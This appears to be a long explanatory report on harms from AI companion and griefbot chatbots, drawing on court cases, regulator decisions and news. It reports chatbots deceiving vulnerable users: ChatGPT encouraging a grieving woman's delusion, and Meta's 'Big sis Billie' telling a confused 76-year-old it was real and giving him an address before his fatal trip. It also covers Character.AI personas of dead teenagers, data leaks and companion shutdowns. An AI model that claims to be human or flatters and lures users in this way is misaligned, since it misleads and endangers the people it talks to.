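No court, regulator or clinical report is known to have documented a griefbot keeping a mourner trapped in grief. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because few people seem to use griefbots, and no count includes those who build one inside a general-purpose chatbot. The harm would also be easy to miss, because a doctor might record only that a patient's grief has lasted a long time.

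The closest clinical case involves a general-purpose chatbot, not a griefbot. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who began using GPT-4o after a 36-hour stretch on call with little sleep. She asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself for her to find. ChatGPT told her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But as she pressed it over another sleepless night, it listed his "digital footprints", told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and said she wasn't crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with him.

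Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days. Three months later she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted a prescription stimulant and again lost sleep. The delusion returned, this time largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. The stimulant, the lack of sleep and her long-standing tendency to magical thinking could explain much of what happened. But Joseph Pierre, the psychiatrist who led the report, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that she had not believed she could reach her brother before that night with the chatbot.

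The danger came from the promise of a digital copy of her brother, though none ever existed. Griefbots are real products, so what ChatGPT told her about resurrection tools was partly true, and this may have made the delusion harder to dismiss.

### Jennifer Crecente and Sewell Setzer

Unlike Barbeau and Kuyda, who chose to make their copies and could stop using them, Drew Crecente did not choose to have his daughter Jennifer copied. On 2 October 2024 a Google alert led him to a Character.AI persona with her full name and yearbook photo. Her ex-boyfriend had shot her dead in Texas in 2006, when she was 18. The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024) reports that the persona's profile falsely described her as a video game journalist. Crecente suspected that an AI had confused her with his brother Brian, who founded a gaming news site.

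Loh's *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot* reports that the persona had already been in at least 69 chats. Crecente filled in the company's support form and received an automated reply. Brian complained to his almost 31,000 followers on X, and within 90 minutes the company replied that it had removed the persona for breaking its impersonation rules. Crecente pointed out that other families might not have a journalist to speak up for them.

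Screenshots and the company's statements show that the persona existed and was removed. The evidence of distress is Crecente's own account, which is easy to believe. He never talked to the chatbot, and its mistakes about his daughter Jennifer made no difference to him, so the explanations that fit the earlier cases, such as sycophancy, saved memories and months of conversation, don't apply. Seeing her name and face on a product was enough to hurt him, though the people chatting with it may have felt no harm.

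Vincent Conitzer, an AI ethicist at Oxford, told Loh that this was "not quite impersonation" because the page made clear the character was an AI, but that it wasn't parody either. In a letter quoted by The Daily Dot, Crecente accused the company of allowing commercial use of a murdered student's identity and demanded that it block any further copies of her.

Five months later, Megan Garcia found chatbots imitating her son Sewell on the app she was suing over his death. *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide* (Nolan, 2025) reports that several used his name and picture. Fortune reviewed their messages, which included "help me" and "Get out of my room, I'm talking to my AI girlfriend". Whoever wrote these lines seems to have been mocking his death.

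Garcia's lawyers said one persona also offered calls in an imitation of Sewell's voice. Meetali Jain, one of the lawyers, tried it and found the voice "eerily similar", according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026). When she told the persona that Sewell's family missed him, it said it missed them too, but added, "I think I can help more people in this consciousness." Her account is the only public evidence of that conversation, but a news organisation saw the text messages.

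Character.AI removed the personas and said it was adding to its blocklist, which is meant to stop users from creating such characters. It had described similar blocklists after the Crecente case. The company almost certainly knew Sewell's name, because his mother had been suing it for five months. The BBC had also found personas of two other dead teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Futurism's *Insult to Injury* found many based on children killed in school shootings, and the company removed only some of them after the reporters flagged them. Garcia's suit ended in a settlement, and no court is known to have ruled on the imitations of Jennifer or Sewell.

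### James Florence's chatbots of a living woman

James Florence, an IT professional from Massachusetts who made chatbots that imitated a living woman, pleaded guilty in April 2025 to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child pornography. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), he admitted using the woman's name, image and personal information to create at least three chatbots on two platforms between about September 2023 and July 2024. If a user asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real home address and add, "Why don't you come over?" GigaLaw's *Man Pleads Guilty to Cyberstalking Using AI Chatbots*, a digest of a Guardian report, identifies her as a university professor. It also lists CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI, which let users design their own companions, among the platforms he used.

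Florence had been harassing women he knew since 2008, long before such chatbots existed, using hacked accounts, doctored nude photographs and fake profiles. The chatbots let him automate part of this. They can hold sexual conversations with many strangers and invite them to the victim's home without anyone having to write the replies, as a fake profile requires. A federal judge sentenced him to nine years in prison on 23 July 2025, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts' *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025). The sentence covers the whole campaign, so it doesn't show how a court would punish the use of chatbots alone.

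A mourner who uses a griefbot is the person it might hurt, and can decide whether the comfort is worth the risk. Drew Crecente and Megan Garcia never used the chatbots that imitated their children, and the professor never used the ones that imitated her. Like Suzanne Adams, they would not have seen a warning shown in the chat. The professor also faced a physical danger that the bereaved parents did not, because strangers had her address. By August 2024 she had received dozens of distressing messages and calls from people she didn't know. Florence had also posted her details on at least 15 websites, so it is impossible to know how many of those people had talked to the chatbots.

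## The man who set out to meet a Meta chatbot

In March 2025 a chatbot gave Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef from Piscataway, New Jersey, the address of a woman who did not exist. He died after a fall on his way to catch a train to meet her. The chatbot was "Big sis Billie", a persona on Facebook Messenger owned by Meta, Facebook's parent company.

Wongbandue's family shared his messages with Reuters, and the story became public that August in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025). Wongbandue had a stroke in 2017. He recovered physically, but his family says he never regained the focus he needed to cook. Apart from his wife and children, his social life was mostly on Facebook, where he stayed up late messaging friends in Thailand. By early 2025 he had bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia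 screening, but the first available appointment was three months away, so he had no diagnosis when he began chatting with Billie.

On the morning of 25 March, Linda found him packing to visit a friend in New York, where he no longer knew anyone. He wouldn't tell her who the friend was, and she thought somebody was luring him there to rob him. She put their daughter, Julie, on the phone to talk him out of it, took him on an errand and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. He left at 8:45 that evening, jogging with a roller bag. About half an hour later he fell near a university car park two miles away and injured his head and neck. The family first learned about Billie when they looked through his phone the next day. He died on 28 March, after three days on life support.

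### A thousand words of conversation

Wongbandue's entire exchange with Billie is about a thousand words long. It began when he typed the letter "T", apparently by accident. Julie told Horwitz that every message from the chatbot after that was "incredibly flirty".

Wongbandue was the first to mention a visit. He called Billie his sister and said it should come and see him in the United States. The chatbot asked whether he meant a "sisterly sleepover" or something more. He replied that he'd had a stroke and was confused, but that he liked Billie. When he wrote that he wasn't going to die before they met, the chatbot said it had feelings "beyond just sisterly love". He tried to slow things down by suggesting that they meet first. Billie offered to come to New Jersey that weekend. He offered to go to Billie instead, and the chatbot told him that it lived a 20-minute drive away and could leave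 the door unlocked.

He then asked several times whether Billie was real. The chatbot answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where it lived, it gave him "123 Main Street, Apartment 404 NYC" and a door code, and asked whether it should expect a kiss.

The man raised the idea of a visit and offered to make the journey, facts missing from accounts in which the chatbot simply lured him to New York. But the chatbot, Billie, made the visit romantic, proposed a date for it and supplied a destination. He also asked whether Billie was real, and a truthful answer could have protected him, but the chatbot said it was.

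A language model can produce that answer without intending to deceive. It was continuing a conversation in the voice of a flirtatious young woman, and a woman in a love story will say yes when asked if she is real. When asked for an address, the model wrote something that looks like one. 123 Main Street is a stock example of an American address, and 404 is the error code for a missing web page. Many readers would have recognised the address as a joke or a placeholder, but Wongbandue packed a bag for the trip.

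Meta put a notice at the top of the chat saying that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under the persona's name in small type. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic, appeared next to its picture. The chat was in the same inbox as the man's messages from family and friends. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that placing chatbots among people's private messages makes them seem more human.

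The label also helped only readers who knew what "AI" meant. When Julie saw the messages and told her mother, a retired nurse named Linda, that Billie was an AI, Linda replied, "It's a what?" Linda's husband was even less likely to understand from two small letters, especially after the chatbot had assured him that it was a real person.

### How far this was control

Wongbandue's trip is closer to the total control people fear than Chail's attack or Pierre's suicide. Chail had chosen his victim before he created Sarai, and Pierre was deeply troubled before he started using Chai, but Wongbandue had no reason to go to New York that night except to meet Billie.

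Billie had very little power over him, though. Unlike the robot in *Ex Machina*, Billie had no goal that his visit would serve. They had exchanged a thousand words, whereas Pierre talked to Eliza for six weeks and Sewell Setzer used Character.AI for ten months. Wongbandue was also still using his own judgment, since he hesitated and asked for reassurance. He believed something false and then did what many people would do if they thought a friend was expecting them. Linda first guessed that it was a scam, which is a better comparison than the films, although a scammer would have wanted his money.

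The argument that the chatbot caused the trip is strong. Julie thinks her father would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not told him it was real. She can't be sure, but he asked repeatedly, which suggests the answer mattered to him. The argument that the trip caused his death is weaker. A confused man of 76 could have fallen on any evening walk, though he was hurrying in the dark with luggage to catch a train.

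Knox and colleagues define harm by comparison with a better-designed companion, and that comparison is unusually easy here. The better companion could have had the same name, face and cheerful manner, as long as it told him it was a chatbot when he asked.

### Meta's internal rules

Meta created this persona itself, although users create most of the personas on its platforms. In autumn 2023 the company launched "Billie", one of 28 AI characters, with the likeness of the model Kendall Jenner. Meta deleted those characters within a year but kept a version of Billie with a different face. The opening line still introduced the chatbot as "your older sister and confidante".

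On the day he published the story of Wongbandue's death, Horwitz also disclosed Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the second Reuters article, explains that Meta's staff and contractors used the rules to decide which behaviour was acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots. According to the document, the behaviour it allowed was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", and Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

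Meta's rules allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to praise the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The rules prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but the chatbots were open to users aged 13 and over, so that limit, as published, did not cover the teenagers allowed to use them. Families suing over sexual role play on Character.AI had to argue about what the company had intended, whereas Meta had put in writing what it would accept.

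The rules on false statements are more directly relevant to Wongbandue's case. They allowed a chatbot to tell someone that advanced colon cancer is typically treated with healing crystals, because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate", although they prohibited definitive medical advice in phrases such as "I recommend". They also allowed a false article about a living member of the British royal family if it carried a disclaimer.

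This approach relies heavily on disclaimers. A notice that a chatbot may be inaccurate might be enough for someone who asks for a satirical article. It is much less useful to someone who asks a character whether she exists, because that person has no particular reason to connect the notice with her answer.

Horwitz found no rule against chatbots claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. Meta may not have thought of this, whereas it explicitly permitted romantic talk with children. The effect was similar, because a contractor applying these rules to Billie's messages would have had no clear grounds for rejecting them.

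The rules may have been so loose because of pressure from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Two people familiar with the meetings told Horwitz that Zuckerberg had scolded product managers for introducing companions too cautiously and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment. This account is second-hand and anonymous, so it is weaker evidence than the Chai co-founder's statement that his company had made its model more emotional and engaging. But both fit Knox and colleagues' hypothesis that pursuing engagement produces harmful traits.

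Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages on romance with children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. It's hard to see how so many departments could approve such an error. Stone also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its ban on sexual role play with minors inconsistently. The company kept the provisions allowing false information and romantic role play with adults, and declined to release the revised document. It would not comment on Wongbandue's death or explain why its chatbots could claim to be real, but said the persona was not Jenner and did not claim to be her.

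### What one death can show

Wongbandue's recorded messages show that a Meta chatbot could persuade a confused man that it was a woman waiting for him. The company's rules, which Meta confirmed, did not forbid this. No court is known to have ruled on whether Meta was responsible for his death.

Billie's messages to Wongbandue were probably normal behavior for the chatbot, not a rare malfunction. Four months after he died, a Reuters reporter chatted with Billie and other Meta personas. They routinely offered themselves as love interests, often suggested meeting in person unprompted, and said they were real. Billie proposed a date at a rooftop bar near Penn Station in Manhattan. The bar exists, so a user who believed the invitation could have gone there.

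Chatbots from other companies have reportedly made the same false claim. Garcia's lawsuit alleges that Character.AI's personas insisted they were real people. In November 2026, West Virginia sued Snap, the maker of Snapchat, over its chatbot My AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat My AI Chatbot* (2026), the state alleges that in tests My AI denied being an AI, claimed to be a 25-year-old man and proposed meeting a tester posing as a 13-year-old. No real child was involved in the tests, but one could have received the same messages.

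None of this shows how often people believe such claims or act on them. A reporter's test conversations are not a sample of what users experience, and Meta is not known to have published how many people talk to Billie or how often its personas claim to be human. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* (2025) lists Wongbandue's death, but it summarises the Reuters story and adds no independent evidence.

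The shortage of similar cases isn't very reassuring either. Wongbandue's death certificate attributes his death to "blunt force injuries of the neck", and a doctor or coroner would have had little reason to ask about a chatbot. The case came to light because his family opened Messenger and decided to talk to a reporter. Someone who travelled to a false address, found nobody there and went home might be too embarrassed to tell anyone.

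### A response centred on children

Politicians reacted to the two Reuters articles within a day, mostly to the rules on children. On 15 August 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation. In his letter to Zuckerberg, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he demanded every version of the rules and the names of the people who decided to change them. He also asked for safety reviews and incident reports that mentioned in-person meetings, one of the few demands that could cover a case like Wongbandue's. Markey, a Democratic senator, again urged Meta to keep minors off its chatbots.

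PPC Land reports that Brazil gave Meta 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas, and that Texas's attorney general began investigating Character.AI and Meta's tool for building chatbots. On 25 August, 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies. They warned that companies that knowingly harmed children would "answer for it" (quoted by 404 Media).

Meta's changes followed the same priorities. In October 2025 Meta announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) that parents would be able to block their teenagers' private chats with AI characters and see which topics they discussed. It said teenagers could already use only a limited group of characters, and not for romance. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide while it built a new version. The suspension also covered people who claimed to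 be adults but whom Meta's software classified as teenagers.

Fortune (2026) reported that Meta disclosed the suspension days before a trial in New Mexico over claims that its platform exposed children to sexual exploitation. *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* (Mills, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a court there ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health. Meta later agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, which *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) mentions as part of the states' scrutiny of social media. Both outcomes are evidence about Meta's social networks, and neither is known to settle anything about Billie.

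None of the changes for teenagers would have helped Wongbandue. An age check would have identified him as an adult. Linda had no equivalent of parental controls, and most adults would reasonably object if their relatives could read or block their messages. Cognitive impairment is also harder to establish than age because it can come and go, and Wongbandue was still waiting for his screening. He told Billie about his stroke and his confusion in their chat, but the chatbot went on flirting.

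A rule against claiming to be human would protect such users without anyone having to identify them. New York and Maine had already passed laws requiring companies to disclose that a chatbot is not a person, and New York's requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Whether repeated reminders work is a separate question. Billie's chat already opened with a notice, but the chatbot did not answer truthfully when Wongbandue asked whether it was real.

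Linda did not want companions banned. She told Horwitz that many people her age are depressed and that a chatbot might help them, but she asked what right Meta had to put romance into social media. Meta has kept it there for adults. *No One Is Like This* (Cole, November 2026) describes a test of the company's AI, Muse, by Vanniall, an adult performer who posed as one of her own fans. Muse refused to portray her as someone who never says no. It then created a supposedly fictional character who was indistinguishable from her and agreed to every sexual advance. Vanniall had asked for a role play and knew she was talking to software, so her test doesn't show how Muse would respond to a confused user who sincerely asked whether the woman was real.

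## Replika in Italy, children's access and leaked conversations

Courts have decided very little in the cases described so far. The most complete official decision about a companion app comes from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, and concerns Replika, the app on which Chail created Sarai. On 2 February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka, Replika's American maker, to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and Luka blocked the app there. In May 2025 the Garante announced that it had fined Luka 5 million euros.

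The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, so it examined what Luka did with users' information and whether the company kept children out. It judged both as they stood on the day of the order. The Garante's full decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), largely upholds three charges. Luka had answered earlier questions by letter, but it did not reply to the formal charges in February 2024 or ask for a hearing. Much of the evidence was Luka's own privacy policy and sign-up process, which are easy to check, so the lack of a defence makes the findings less doubtful than it would in most unopposed cases.

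### What Luka did with the messages

Luka used people's messages to generate the chatbot's replies to them and to improve the underlying language model. To improve the model, it used people's reactions to replies (such as "love" or "offensive"), their ratings of conversations, and snippets of the surrounding text. Luka said it shuffled the snippets and removed names, addresses and other identifiers from them, so no personal data went into developing the model.

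Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, such as the person's consent or the need to fulfil a contract, and must tell people which basis it relies on. In Replika's privacy policy, Luka said only that it processed data when the service required it, when users had consented, or when the law otherwise authorised it. The policy did not connect these reasons to particular uses or give a legal basis for developing the model. Luka later submitted an undated risk assessment in which it called model development a "legitimate interest", but did not include the argument the law requires for that basis.

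The Garante found that Luka, Replika's developer, had not identified its legal bases for processing users' data, but left open whether it could have had valid ones. *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, goes further than that finding when it says that Replika "lacked a legal basis" for the processing.

A separate inquiry is meant to answer that question. In *AI*, the press release announcing the fine, the Garante said it had asked Luka what data the company used to train the model, how it had assessed the risks and whether it had made the data anonymous. Deleting names does not always make data anonymous, because a snippet that mentions a rare illness and a job in a small town could identify its writer to people who live there. The Garante is not known to have published a result.

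The second charge concerned the rest of the privacy policy. It was available only in English, although Luka offered the app in Italy, and it didn't specify how long Luka kept conversations. In it, Luka asked children under 13 not to submit data but didn't mention that 13-to-17-year-olds were barred too. Luka also wrote that people consented to the transfer of their data to the United States by using Replika, but it told the Garante that no transfer took place in the legal sense, because it collected the data directly from users. The data was nonetheless stored on Amazon's servers in the United States. Luka had corrected some of these faults by April 2025, but the policy was still only in English and gave no storage period.

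### An adult service without age checks

Luka said Replika was only for adults, but before the block people could sign up with a name, an email address and a gender. Luka claimed its mobile app already had an age gate, but the Garante concluded there had been no age check. The app also did not block users who said they were under 18. Children could therefore receive sexually explicit replies.

The Garante treated this as a violation of data minimisation, the principle that a company may collect only the data it needs. Luka claimed that Replika was for adults, and a service for adults doesn't need data from children, so Luka was collecting too much whenever a child used the app. The Garante dropped a related charge about children's consent because Luka did not offer Replika to children and so had no duty to arrange for their consent.

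In June 2023 the Garante agreed to lift the block if Luka met six conditions. They included an age gate, a waiting period before anyone turned away could try again, and a plan for keeping children out, possibly by analysing what users wrote. In July Luka reported that it had met all six. It had also stopped offering sexual conversations to new users.

Before its April 2025 decision, the Garante tested the new checks and found them easy to get around. A child who had lied about their age at sign-up could later enter their real birthdate in their profile and keep using the app. A child could also avoid the 24-hour waiting period by opening a private browsing window and giving a different email address. The language analysis responded only when someone said unambiguously that they were under 18, and the app then asked them to confirm that they were over 18. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to fix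 these faults.

A child could exploit these weaknesses without any technical skill. They are also a good reason for caution about how companies describe their own safeguards, since Luka had told the regulator almost two years earlier that the measures were ready.

### What the decision leaves open

The Garante did not rule that Replika had manipulated anyone, made anyone dependent or caused an injury. It did not identify any child who used the app in its decision, or estimate how many did. It cited cases of self-harm that foreign media had associated with the chatbot to support its view of the risk, but did not name the cases or examine their causes. Chail was 19 when he joined, so even a fully accurate age check would not have kept him out.

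The decision also does not address the question most closely tied to companionship, which is whether confiding in a chatbot counts as consent to the company's use of what the user shares. The GDPR gives extra protection to data about subjects such as health, sex life and religion, which people often discuss with a companion. The Garante's 2023 order had cited this rule, and Luka replied that users gave explicit consent by sharing such information spontaneously. The formal charges did not include the issue, so the Garante never ruled on it.

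The findings may not be final. The Garante's website lists an appeal as pending, and no ruling on it is known. Another Italian case shows how the appeal could succeed without clearing Luka. On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the Garante's 15 million euro fine against OpenAI over ChatGPT. PPC Land reports that the judgment was based almost entirely on a procedural point about jurisdiction, rather than on whether OpenAI had protected people's data.

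Luka also disputes the Garante's jurisdiction. The regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment normally leads cross-border cases, and Luka said it had staff in the Netherlands who made decisions about Replika. The Garante rejected this because Luka named no Dutch company, gave no address and provided no documents. If Luka proves the claim in court, the court could annul the fine even though nobody has shown that the app checked ages.

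Regulators can change products without a lasting fine, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) points out, though the annulment has led some commentators to write off this kind of enforcement. OpenAI added a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. Similarly, Replika added an age gate within months of being blocked, while the fine came more than two years after the block. The article also describes the OpenAI decision as the only final one in Europe about the period when generative AI reached the public. That leaves out the Replika decision, which covers the app as it was in February 2023.

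### Requests, complaints and findings elsewhere

The Garante has since reached a second finding against a companion company. It opened an investigation of Character Technologies on 7 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert, about two weeks after Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida. The Garante fined the company 158,000 euros in July 2026. Help Consumatori's *Intelligenza artificiale, il Garante privacy sanziona Character.AI* (2026) reports that the Garante found shortcomings in the information given to users, the protection of minors and the age checks. The company was also late in preparing its data protection impact assessment, in which a company examines the risks its use of data poses to people.

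Character.AI accepted minors, so the Garante was partly concerned with how the app treated them. The Garante ordered the company to make its age checks work, stop blocked minors from registering again and make minors' profiles private by default. It fined the company about a thirtieth of what it had fined Luka and gave it 120 days to report what it had done.

American regulators have asked many questions about companions but have established less. In January 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project, the Young People's Alliance and Encode, three advocacy groups, filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accusing Replika of deceptive advertising and of a design that encourages emotional dependence. These claims are much closer to the popular fears than anything in the Italian decision, but they remain allegations. Anyone can send the FTC a complaint, and the agency is not known to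 have ruled on this one.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they tested their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, made money from engagement, and used what people said in conversations. Luka was not among the recipients. The companies had to answer, but the FTC issued the orders under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders show that the agency was concerned, but not whether any of the companies' chatbots caused harm. The FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 followed other safety incidents, so they are not evidence about companions.

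Australia's online safety regulator also sent legal notices in October 2025 demanding information from four companion companies, including Character Technologies and Chai Research. Its March 2026 report is more informative than the notices because it describes Chai's failure to refer users to support services, but it is not a penalty or a court judgment.

News coverage often fails to distinguish between these steps. In *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, Mills (2026) lists settlements in death cases, the Replika fine and a 67-page complaint to the FTC, and concludes that together they establish "concrete legal liability" for emotionally designed AI products. Of these, only the fine rests on a finding, which concerns data and age checks. The claims in lawsuits by states such as Kentucky also remain allegations.

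### Leaks of intimate conversations

The Garante was concerned with what Luka itself did with people's data. Security failures at other companies have exposed companion data to outsiders.

In September 2024 a hacker stole a database from Muah.AI, a site that offered uncensored AI girlfriends, and passed it to 404 Media. Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people when their details have leaked, counted 1.9 million email addresses in it. The database also contained users' prompts describing the characters or images they wanted. Many were sexual, and some described the sexual abuse of children. The hacker told 404 Media that the site was a collection of open-source projects "duct-taped together", with vulnerabilities that were easy to find. That description of the site's security rests on the hacker's word, but the theft itself is well established.

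The best evidence of misuse is second-hand. The security firm Malwarebytes relayed reports that criminals had contacted IT workers whose details were in the Muah.AI database and demanded access to their employers' systems. If the reports are true, criminals tried to use people's private fantasies to attack companies unconnected to Muah.AI. No court is known to have confirmed any such case.

In August 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews found that the Hong Kong developer of two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left a server open to the internet without a password or any other access control. Anyone who found the server, which ran Kafka, software that passes data between parts of a system, could read messages between users and their companions. Cybernews counted more than 43 million messages and over 600,000 images and videos from about 400,000 users. The developer closed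 the server after Cybernews reported the problem.

The exposed data included IP addresses and device identifiers, but not names or email addresses. Someone with another leaked database containing the same identifiers might have been able to link a conversation to a person. Nobody has shown that this happened, or that anyone besides the researchers copied the messages. The leak breached the privacy of the 400,000 people, but whether any of them suffered further harm is unknown.

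An open server or a badly built website is an ordinary security failure that might expose addresses and orders at an online shop. At a companion app, it can expose more damaging material, because the app is designed to get people to talk about themselves and has to store some of what they say for the companion to remember it. People can't cancel a leaked conversation about their marriage or their sexual wishes the way they can cancel a stolen bank card. The messages may also describe a spouse or a friend who never used the app.

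Some people may also mistake a chatbot for a human. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips quotes a Character.AI character that replied "Yes, I am" when asked in November 2026 whether it was human. Most people would take this as part of the story. A person who believed it, as Wongbandue believed Billie, would think they were confiding in one woman and might never consider that a company was storing the conversation.

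Leaked role play can also be misleading. A violent or sexual scene may be fiction, and an email address in a stolen database doesn't prove that its owner wrote the prompt stored with it. But a blackmailer can succeed without proof if the victim is afraid of being asked about the material. Victims may also keep quiet out of embarrassment, so the lack of confirmed extortion cases is weak evidence that none occurred.

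## Companions changed or shut down by their makers

Italy's order against Replika covered only people in Italy, but Luka responded with a change that upset users around the world. Other companies have since altered or withdrawn companions that people had grown attached to. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In 11 of them, the company removed a character, a model or a whole service. In most of the others, it changed the underlying model, capped how much users could talk or restricted what they could talk about. Users got no adequate warning in 20 of the 30 cases. Apart from outright closures, the list includes only changes that users were known to have complained about, so it can't show how often companies make changes without upsetting anyone.

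### Replika's update of February 2023

In early February 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika without telling users in advance. The feature had been part of the paid subscription. Roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Companions that had returned users' advances now replied, "let's change the subject". Moderators of the Replika forums on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

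Users could still talk to a character with the same name, but many felt it was no longer the same companion. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that they called it "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". People on the free version, who had never had the erotic feature, also complained that their companion's personality had changed.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. They used a language model to classify each post as positive, negative or neutral. Before the update on 3 February, the forums had about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day. Afterwards they had 60 positive and 141 negative. The negative share of posts rose by 11 percentage points. To check whether people simply complain more in February, the researchers looked at the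 same weeks of 2022, when the negative share fell by 1 point. It also fell after a different Replika update in June 2023.

The number of posts that mentioned a refund rose from 3 to 321. The number containing phrases from a list of mental health terms, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63, which was less than 1% of posts. Software can misread such posts, so two of the researchers read some themselves. Of 100 posts that the software had labelled sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to losing their Replika altogether. The researchers also read 100 posts that seemed to involve serious problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly mentioned a mental health struggle, but 32 of the posts blamed changes to Replika.

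This is good evidence that the update distressed some of Replika's most enthusiastic users. It doesn't show what share of all users felt that way, because people with a complaint are more likely to post, and daily posts quadrupled.

In follow-up experiments, the researchers asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Those who read that their companion had turned cold and rejected them rated how much they expected to mourn the original at about 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for those whose companion stayed the same. The rating for the cold companion fell to 39 when the company in the scenario also let users go back to the old version. Luka offered a similar option on 24 March 2023, letting people who had joined before February restore their original Replika.

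Another experiment used a scenario from the film *Her*. Some of the 302 participants read that their companion could now talk with over 8,000 other people at once and was in love with over 600 of them. They agreed that it had become more capable, but their expected mourning averaged 40, compared with 21 for an update that only improved the companion's command of language and 14 for no change. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that users mourn when they think the original companion has gone, even if the new one is technically better. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause than the Reddit posts, though people may not accurately predict how they would feel after a real update.

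### The closure of Soulmate

Some Replika users got their old companions back after seven weeks. Users of Soulmate, a smaller companion app, lost theirs for good when it closed in September 2023. They had about a week's notice.

That week also gave Jaime Banks, who studies relationships between people and machines at Syracuse University, time to set up a study. She got ethics approval within about 24 hours, she told Scientific American. In *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024), Banks analysed what 58 users wrote about the loss in the days before and after the shutdown. Most described it as a literal or metaphorical death. For some it was the loss of a close friend or the love of their life, according to Syracuse University's *ai at ischool*. Some also reported anxiety and sleep problems, Nguyen and colleagues note.

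These users told Banks that they knew the chatbot wasn't a real person, but that their feelings about the connection were real. People can evidently grieve for a companion even when they know it is software, though knowing this may protect them from a mistake like Wongbandue's.

Most of the users coped by saving their companion's persona and recreating it on another platform, often with the companion's help. But the new model will phrase things differently, and it won't have the old conversations unless the user saved them.

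Banks recruited volunteers through an online forum, and anyone who hardly noticed the closure had little reason to reply. Her study also can't show how long the grief lasted. Advance notice of the closure probably eased the grief. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they knew in advance that an AI interaction would end, especially if they were strongly attached.

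### GPT-4o's replacement, return and retirement

On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. ChatGPT looked the same, but people who had given the chatbot a name and a character could feel as if they were talking to a stranger. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one user wrote. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users.

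In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from roughly that first week. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user regretted not being able to say goodbye. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai notes that people may exaggerate their grief in public.

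Much of the anger was about having no say. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to refer to rights or consent (28 percent versus 15 percent), but they weren't clearly more likely to use the language of grief. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger analysis, offers similar evidence. Of roughly 57,000 classifiable posts, about 15 percent described experiences with GPT-4o, and another 15 percent were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company.

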